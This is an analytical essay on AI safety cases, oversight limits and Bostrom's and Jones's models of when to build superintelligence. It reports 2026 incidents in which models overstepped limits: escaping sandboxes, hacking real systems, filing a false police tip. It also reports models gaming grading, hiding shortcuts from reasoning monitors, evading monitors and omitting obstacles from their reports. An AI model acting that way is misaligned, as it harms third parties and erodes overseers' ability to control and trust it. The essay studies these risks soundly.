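A safety case breaks a claim about risk into smaller claims and supports each with evidence that an outsider can check. Aviation regulators, for example, expect failures that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer cannot show this with test flights, because one aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail, and argue that several independent parts would have to fail together to destroy the aircraft.

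AI developers can run far more trials than aircraft makers can. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For a million trials without a failure, that limit is about three in a million. But this works only if the trials resemble real use, because a model that detected tests and behaved well only during them could pass all million.

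Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** the system might be able to cause one, but safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could get past the safeguards, but it would behave as intended anyway.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that people already have good reason to trust judge the system to be safe.

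Inability is the easiest of these to support with tests, but the argument expires once a model becomes capable enough.

### METR's review of Anthropic's claim

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its models between February and July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

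Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case. It argues that Anthropic's models probably have no strong abilities that they hide from testers, and that their known misalignment would do little harm. It says a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. But if a model did, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, so the argument relies heavily on such misalignment being very unlikely.

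Anthropic bases its overall judgement on four claims, which concern earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, the training of the current models, and the tests of their alignment. It calls hidden misalignment "unlikely" based on two of these claims and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two, so the overall judgement depends on how independent the claims are. Two pieces of evidence that each cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of five would together cut them by a factor of 25 if they were independent, but by only five if the same weakness could explain both. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, is such a weakness, because it could have distorted the tests of both earlier and current models. Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its argument.

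METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its feedback led to some changes in wording and method, but the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

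Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

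In the spring, METR had reached a similar verdict on a different threat, that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development in some field. Anthropic rated the risk of this causing a catastrophe as very low, based partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found the sample too small, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". If METR had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do such work, so its reassurance again came from the model's lack of ability.

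By the autumn this reassurance was weaker. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had become too easy to separate its strongest models. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, now for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had doubled, though with significant uncertainty, because much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways. If the estimate is roughly right, a safety argument based on what models cannot do will stop holding sooner than it would have a year ago.

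Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for its agreement to count for much. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. People also move between Anthropic and METR. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced plans to join METR.

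These ties would disqualify a financial auditor, but they have not silenced METR, which has published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. Gyges's other complaint, that METR has no authority Anthropic cannot revoke, is more serious. METR can call a safety argument inadequate, but Anthropic can carry on as before, whereas an aircraft whose safety case fails does not fly. The campaigner Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

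### Models that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shepparton News describes an autonomous agent, powered by two advanced models, that broke in to meet the goal of a cybersecurity test, while Benton describes hundreds of agents. OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then decided case by case which work could restart.

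OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes further measures. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Its new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30. The system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

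In September another agent escaped, from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI had begun to strengthen its sandboxes only weeks before. The two pauses show that a leading developer can stop for safety while its rivals carry on, and OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage in arguing for shared limits. But both pauses followed an escape, whereas a safety case would have had to show in advance that the containment would hold.

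Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to somebody's real computer system during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluators had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also explains how the company found the incidents. It first searched about 141,000 evaluation transcripts but missed a set that included the fourth incident, which dated from January. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million, and had Claude review the flagged ones. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. The scale of the search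 is reassuring, but Claude was judging other Claude models, so a shared blind spot could have hidden further cases.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%), in ways that affected real people and organisations. All the runs come from a single evaluation, so this rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

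On 9 October Anthropic reported on a wider set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

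Anthropic at first played down what the July disclosures showed about its models. In a letter that it later walked back, it told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents both to poor security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A later experiment supports the view that the models were partly at fault. Anthropic edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the target was real, and Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

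The models otherwise stayed with the exercises they had been given, and sometimes tried to stop. None concealed its actions or worked with other agents. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that current models are plotting to gain power, but quite good evidence that they do not reliably stay within limits. A safety case based on control also needs someone to notice a breach quickly, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January breach.

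Both companies have since changed their practices. Anthropic slowed some of its training and now has a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This should make a repeat less likely, provided the classifier recognises the next attempt.

### Test results for and against

Newer models often do better on alignment tests. On one measure of reckless behaviour by agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, while the final version of Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, failed 0.8%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own results, also covers a harder test in which the evaluators wrote the start of the model's response. Mythos Preview then took destructive actions in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. In everyday monitoring, Anthropic found Mythos Preview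 evading restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, which would still allow up to 100,000 evasions in a billion responses.

OpenAI reported smaller gains in November, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent that substantially reduce these omissions. Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

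These results are real improvements, but a model can score better because it behaves better or because it has learned what the tests look for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders find it hard to tell which has happened, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. OpenAI's own tests add to the doubt, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

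Fixing one failure also does not rule out others. Anthropic has greatly reduced misbehaviour in its 2025 blackmail tests, but in newer simulations it found agents altering records, hiding a change to a program, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person acting on their behalf.

Training can also easily spoil the evidence that a model's written reasoning provides. OpenAI relies partly on this reasoning, called the "chain of thought", to catch bad intentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall would have looked like progress to anyone who read only the reasoning.

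This was one run, and Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But other developers have made similar mistakes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August, including frequent exposure of chains of thought to grading pressure and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. OpenAI officials also acknowledge that it remains unclear how well this kind of monitoring works. The monitors are still useful for catching a careless model, but they provide much weaker evidence about a model that has learned to hide its reasons.

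### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Developers hope that trusted AI systems will supervise stronger ones when people no longer can, an approach called scalable oversight. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well it works in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the paper that Max Tegmark described in his debate with Dean Ball. They treated oversight as a contest between two players of unequal ability and scored it with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating *E*ₒ in the contest and the supervised system has rating *E*ₛ, then

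P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₛ − *E*ₒ)/400)).

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance. A deficit of 400 points reduces it to 1/11, or about 9%.

A system's general ability does not translate directly into skill at a particular contest. Engels and colleagues found that skill stays flat while a system is too weak to play, rises roughly in a straight line as the system improves, and levels off once it has mastered the task. The slope can also differ between the two sides, so some contests favour the overseer. After checking this model on a version of the game Nim, they applied it to four kinds of oversight. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the overseer succeeded this often:

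| Contest | Overseer's success |
|---|---|
| Debate, in which the overseer argues for the right answer before a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding hidden opponents | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, finding a deliberately planted flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames, preventing a simulated escape | 9.4% |

Success fell further as the gap grew. The 92% failure rate that Tegmark quoted is close to the results for Wargames and Backdoor Code, but debate did far better, so the choice of method matters.

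The paper also studied nested oversight, in which one system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller steps make each contest easier, but every additional step is another chance to fail. A simplified calculation shows how these effects trade off. It divides a gap of 400 points into equal steps, gives the overseer a fixed advantage at each step, and assumes that a single failure ruins the whole chain:

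| Overseer's advantage | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Nesting makes matters worse unless the overseer has an advantage. Even then it helps only a little, and two steps work better than four. Developers would therefore gain more from tasks that favour the overseer than from a longer chain. A task can favour the overseer because checking an answer is much easier than producing it. This is true of mathematics, but probably not of much of what a superintelligence might do.

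The percentages for the four contests are not forecasts for superintelligence, because they come from games between language models of the time, and real supervisors could combine several methods. A supervisor that catches one attempt in ten may also learn enough to prevent the next nine, if the first failures are survivable. The study does show that oversight can get worse as models improve, even if the overseers improve just as fast in absolute terms, because the result depends on the difference between them. It also gives some numerical support for Aguirre's argument that control fails as the gap widens, but it does not rule out methods that fail more slowly.

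### From the models of 2026 to superintelligence

Optimists expect alignment methods to improve along with capability. Failure rates on known problems have fallen quickly, and more capable models can help with the research, as Claude did in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards grow stronger as the models do. The incidents also fit this view fairly well, since the models pushed too hard to finish a task, a fault developers can train against, and none tried to seize power.

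Some people who worry about superintelligence accept much of this about present models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), first written for colleagues at Anthropic, calls most current models "pretty well aligned". evhub would probably choose the fully thought-out values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person, but is still very worried about future systems. These opinions are compatible, because good behaviour in systems that people can still check is limited evidence of how systems will behave when people can no longer check them.

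Alignment could also improve steadily but not fast enough. Suppose a new generation of models takes dangerous actions 30 times less often, roughly the improvement in the test of reckless agents. If companies give the new models ten times as much work, and each failure does ten times as much damage, the expected harm still more than triples (10 × 10 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3). This example is invented, but the optimists do need to show that failure rates will fall faster than the models' workload and power grow.

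Anthropic's own rating of the risk from misalignment got worse over the past year. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company rated the risk from misalignment "low", which is one step worse. Part of the change could reflect a more honest assessment, since the company had learned of several incidents in between, but the worse rating is still hard to reconcile with the idea that safety is comfortably keeping up.

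A superintelligence would also outdo people at hacking and persuasion, so a developer could not use the argument that persuaded METR, that the system lacks the ability to do harm. The developer would have to rely on the other three arguments: control, trustworthiness and deference. The oversight study gives reasons to doubt control when the overseer is much less capable than the system. To show trustworthiness, the developer would need tests that a superintelligence could not recognise, or a way to read its aims directly from its internal workings. To rely on deference, the developer would need advisers already shown to be trustworthy, so the problem of establishing trustworthiness would remain.

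The record of 2026 shows that developers have not met the statement's safety condition, though it cannot show that a superintelligence would be dangerous. METR, which had better access than most outsiders, thought the risk from existing models was low but could not reach that conclusion from Anthropic's evidence on alignment and safeguards. A developer that cannot make a convincing safety case for a model it can test every day cannot yet make one for a far more capable system.

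Developers could build a better record by publishing predictions. Before training a model, a company would state how often it expected the model to break rules in particular settings, and an outside group would measure the actual rate with tests the company had not seen. Accurate predictions over several generations, including some with large jumps in ability, would give scientists a reason to trust an extrapolation. Anthropic warns in its August assessment that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and testing a series of these predictions would be one way to find out whether they do.

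## Bostrom's calculation of what waiting would cost

If developers had to correctly predict the behaviour of several generations of models before being trusted with a superintelligence, the wait would last years. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a safe superintelligence might save many of them. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long a wait would be justified despite these deaths. His 2014 book did much to make people take the dangers of superintelligence seriously, but here he concludes that people alive today should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe.

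Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient, but without it the disease soon will. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics of AI companies often use. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

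The paper takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts the interests of people who already exist and gives no weight to whether future generations come into being. It also sets aside exotic possibilities, such as our living in a simulation. Bostrom claims only that it is worth knowing what follows from the person-affecting view, not that the view is the right one overall.

### Building now or never

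Suppose people have *L*₀ years left on average without superintelligence and *L*₁ years with a safe one, and that building it carries a probability *p* of killing everyone at once. Building gives an average of (1 − *p*)*L*₁ years, so it beats never building when

*p* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. For *L*₁ he assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries about 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year, and if that rate never rose with age, people would live another 1,400 years on average. The threshold is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

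At a 90% risk, for example, building superintelligence still gives people an average of 140 more years of life, more than three times what they can expect now. But that average combines a nine in ten chance of immediate death with a one in ten chance of an enormously long life, and many people would refuse that bet.

The threshold also depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if life also became twice as good.

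The 97% figure makes this comparison look more important to the dispute over limits than it is, because few supporters of limits want to give up superintelligence for ever. The prohibition proposed in the 2025 statement would end once its conditions were met. It is more useful to compare building superintelligence now with building it later.

### The price of one year

About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If the risk today is 20%, building now would have given each of those people an 80% chance of being saved, so waiting a year lowers the average chance of survival by 0.75% × 80%, or 0.6 percentage points. Waiting is therefore worthwhile roughly when a year of safety work cuts the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points, from 20% to below 19.4%.

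The same sum works in lives. Of the 62 million people who die during the year, about 50 million would otherwise have been saved. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, so 0.6 points is also about 50 million. (This assumes that superintelligence would stop people dying as soon as it arrived, and it ignores the ordinary year of life that everyone else enjoys during the wait.)

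A reduction of 0.6 points is only a thirtieth of the original risk, which seems a modest goal for a year's research. Bostrom's model requires a larger reduction because it turns the 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. That is more than three times the actual rate, since most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. At a rate of 2.5% and a risk of 20%, each year of waiting must reduce the risk by about 2 points to break even. This simplification makes short waits look considerably more harmful than they are.

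### How long to wait

The full model lets safety improve continuously. Call the yearly death rate *m*₀ before superintelligence and *m*₁ after it, and let the risk of catastrophe fall at a continuous rate *r*. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

and should launch immediately if it is already lower. The starting risk affects how long this takes but not the level of risk at which they should launch. Some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are:

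| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

(The falls are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18%.)

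When the starting risk is high, the best wait is longest if safety improves at a slow or moderate rate. If safety improves very fast, the work is soon done, and if it hardly improves, waiting does little to reduce the risk while people continue to die.

The inflated death rate makes the best wait look much shorter than it is. For a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the table gives a best wait of eight months. With the actual death rate, allowed to rise a little as today's population ages, the same formula gives roughly ten years, and the risk at launch would be about 7% instead of 19%. The best wait is still years rather than centuries, but the corrected result doesn't support launching almost at once.

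Bostrom then adds **discounting**, which gives less weight to years further in the future. At 3% a year, a year of life a decade from now counts for about three-quarters as much as one today. A life of 1,400 years shrinks to the equivalent of about 33, and a life of 40 years to about 18. The threshold for building now rather than never therefore drops from 97% to 44%, which means most of the original figure came from counting years centuries away as much as next year.

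People may also dislike **risk**. In the paper's main version, the value of a life rises with its length to the power 0.74, which is within the range health economists have estimated. A person with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between immediate death and twice their remaining years, but would accept it for slightly more than two and a half times as many. Many people would probably still refuse, which suggests that the paper assumes rather mild risk aversion for a decision like this one.

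With safety improving by 10% a year, the assumptions change the best wait as follows:

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounting at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life becomes twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

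Discounting does not always favour waiting, because impatient people want superintelligence sooner if it would make life much better. In the version of the calculation where life becomes twice as good and the starting risk is 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

None of these changes produces a launch that most people would call safe. In the last row of the table, a society that started with a 50% risk would wait more than eight years and then launch with about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

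### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

Safety research may go faster once AGI exists, because researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall". In one set of scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months, then at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that, so it has nearly halved after about 16 months. If AGI were available today with a risk of 20% or 50%, the best pause in these scenarios would last about that long.

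It can then make sense to reach AGI sooner. If AGI would normally take ten years and the starting risk is 50%, the optimal launch date in the model is 8.7 years earlier than the default. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause before full deployment.

This advice has a serious weakness because it rests on a model in which catastrophe can happen only at launch. In that model, researchers can keep a finished AGI in the laboratory for a year and study it at no risk. But in 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real computer systems while the companies were still testing or training them. If a system capable of causing a catastrophe could do the same, the risk would begin before the pause, and hurrying to reach the pause would look much less attractive.

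A more elaborate version of the model includes safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. Tests help in every scenario, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by revealing a reason to wait. However, a dangerous system that could recognise the tests might pass them more often than the model assumes, and people might then launch it sooner than they would have without testing.

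The late pause also requires a developer that can stop without being overtaken immediately. Bostrom likes the idea of a company using up its lead over competitors, because such a pause requires no new authority and ends when somebody catches up. He admits that current leads are a matter of months.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom (2003) reached a very different conclusion about speed two decades earlier in *Astronomical Waste*. He starts from the number of people who could live if humanity settled other star systems. Even on his most conservative estimate, each second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. He still puts safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. He concludes that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage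 point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since one percent of a billion years is ten million years.

For people alive today, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 20 months, assuming a 20% risk and the actual death rate. The two figures differ by a factor of several million, so the choice of whose lives to count matters far more than anything in the tables above.

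The papers are consistent with each other. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, because those people need the technology before they die. The 2026 paper analyzes that tradeoff numerically and leaves future generations to a possible later analysis.

Some readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to leaving out future people. One critic argued online that existing people care about the future of humanity, so a calculation for existing people should include that concern. Bostrom answered that governments in practice spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations, and that philosophers often work out what a single view implies. Both points are fair, but neither is a reason to settle the question by counting only existing people. Someone who cared about future people even slightly,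 and simply added up the values, would end up close to the 2003 conclusion.

Governments may have good reason not to add up future lives this way. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that the argument from future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, so a democratic government cannot base its policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

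Counting future generations doesn't always favour delay, either. A safe superintelligence might protect humanity from engineered diseases and other new weapons, so waiting leaves people exposed to those for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the other risks combined. Suppose those other risks add up to 0.1% a year and superintelligence would remove them. If the AI risk is 20%, waiting a year would need to cut it by only about 0.08 percentage points to keep the total risk from rising. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the same two dangers and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. That is well below the risks that are often acceptable for people alive today in Bostrom's model.

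### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extra wealth could justify a risk of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about six times what an average person consumes in a year. Suppose that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. That risk is equivalent to losing 1% × 6, or 6%, of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so using the AI is worthwhile. If the yearly risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, and society should stop using the AI at once.

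As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In the 1% case, they should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, the parameter economists use to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, society runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction reaches about one in three. If γ is 2, society stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%.

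A second version of the model has a single risk at the moment of adoption. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking, on the assumption that people would otherwise live to about 100:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because wealth can make people only so much better off. Longer life can justify a larger risk, because the gain and the possible loss are both measured in years of life. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends mostly on medicine. A company that promised cheap goods and rapid growth but not longer lives would have a poor argument for risking everyone's survival.

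In this model, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk above 90% if AI halves the death rate, because many future generations would also live longer. The apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste* arises because Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it. If society declines AI, future generations never get the longer lives, whereas in *Astronomical Waste* they can get them later.

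Jones says the model omits investment in safety, and that it may be best to delay while the risk can still be reduced. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends the model to include a pause for safety work. After a later correction to the code, pausing turned out to be the best choice in some cases that the original results had missed. Jones also notes that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and treating it as worse would lower the acceptable risk.

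Society can also pay to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses US agencies' value of about $10 million per life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of average income. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP every year on reducing the risk is justified in most scenarios, even after allowing for the chance that the money achieves little and giving no weight to future generations. Bostrom's tables treat the rate of safety progress as given, but a government that spent this much might raise it, for example from 10% a year towards 50%. That would lower the risk at launch and, if the starting risk were 50% or more, also shorten the wait.

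### Whether longer lives require superintelligence

The case for speed assumes that people will keep dying at about the present rate unless somebody builds superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that a breakthrough against ageing would change this considerably. If people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years and lose fewer lives than in a ten-year wait at present. Foreseeing the breakthrough would be enough, because people could then expect to be alive at the later date.

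Medical progress without superintelligence might come from ordinary research or from the narrower systems that Aguirre calls Tool AI. Bostrom expects large reductions in mortality to take a while, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. That is a reasonable objection to hopes of quick progress by these routes, but it also applies to superintelligence, which would still have to manufacture drugs and, unless it could predict their effects almost perfectly, test them on people.

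One commenter complained that the paper models eight schedules of safety progress but never estimates the chance of such a breakthrough. The paper tests what happens if mortality collapses when AGI becomes available. In the scenario where AGI exists today with a 50% risk, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 years with a lower discount rate. Without a probability for the breakthrough, we can't tell how much weight to give these longer pauses. Funding research on ageing would help in any case, since it saves lives and reduces the losses from waiting.

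### Who would live longer

Bostrom's *L*₁ is an average, and a policy can greatly raise average life expectancy while making most people worse off. His model gives everyone the same treatment, but suppose only one person in ten received it and the rest kept their 40 years. The average would be 176 years, and the risk threshold for building now rather than never would still be 77%. Yet nine people in ten would gain nothing, and any risk at all would leave them worse off.

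Treatments often become cheap, and a generous superintelligence or government might give them to everybody. But the gradual disempowerment argument is a reason to doubt that this would happen automatically, because governments that no longer needed people as workers or soldiers would have less incentive to look after them.

The model also counts catastrophe as the loss of all remaining years, so no outcome in it can be worse than death. A commenter, cousin_it, objected that the powerful might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another replied that machines better than people at everything would remove the economic reason for servitude, though not the desire to dominate. Nobody can sensibly estimate how likely this is, but even a small chance of a very long, miserable life would count heavily in a calculation that gives so much weight to very long, happy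 ones.

### Consent to the risk

Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, objected in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the heart surgery analogy leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a utilitarian planner decide when to operate. People may want their children to live happily, or want to live in a world they understand, and a count of healthy years doesn't capture that. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and thought that concern for children favours waiting while concern for parents favours speed.

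Even people who care only about themselves would differ on how long to wait. If the risk from launching is 20%, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country should want a year's delay if it cuts that risk by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Somebody with a 10% chance of dying within the year would want a cut of at least 8 percentage points for the same delay. Bostrom argues that if policy gave extra weight to people who are badly off, the best launch date would come earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He considers the opposite view, that people who reach 70 have already had a full life, but rejects it for a world in which old people could be healthy again.

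The objection that the young haven't agreed to the gamble on superintelligence is less decisive than it first seems, because waiting also harms dying people who haven't agreed to a ban. Still, a dying patient can take an experimental drug without endangering the neighbours, whereas nobody can try superintelligence without putting others at risk. We also don't usually allow a doctor to operate on people who have refused, even when the operation would probably lengthen their lives.

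Eight billion people cannot all agree on a decision that affects them, so the realistic substitute is public approval. Most Americans polled for the 2025 statement wanted no superhuman AI until someone had confirmed it was safe. Bostrom's calculation might change some of their minds, and using it that way would be legitimate, but it does not entitle a company to take the risk on their behalf.

### A pause that never ends

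A short pause would lead to some deaths, but a permanent one would forgo everything that superintelligence could offer. Bostrom thinks people might keep putting off the launch. Even without procrastination, the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, and their successors would have the same reason to wait. The risk of a permanent pause is greatest under a single international body, because no competitor could force it to launch. A campaign that made the idea of superintelligence shameful would also be harder to reverse than a technical decision to wait for better tests.

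Suppose a five-year pause would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, but about 3.75% of people would die in the meantime. If only the lifespans of existing people matter, the model implies that the pause is clearly worthwhile if it is certain to end. If it might become permanent, it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below about 8%.

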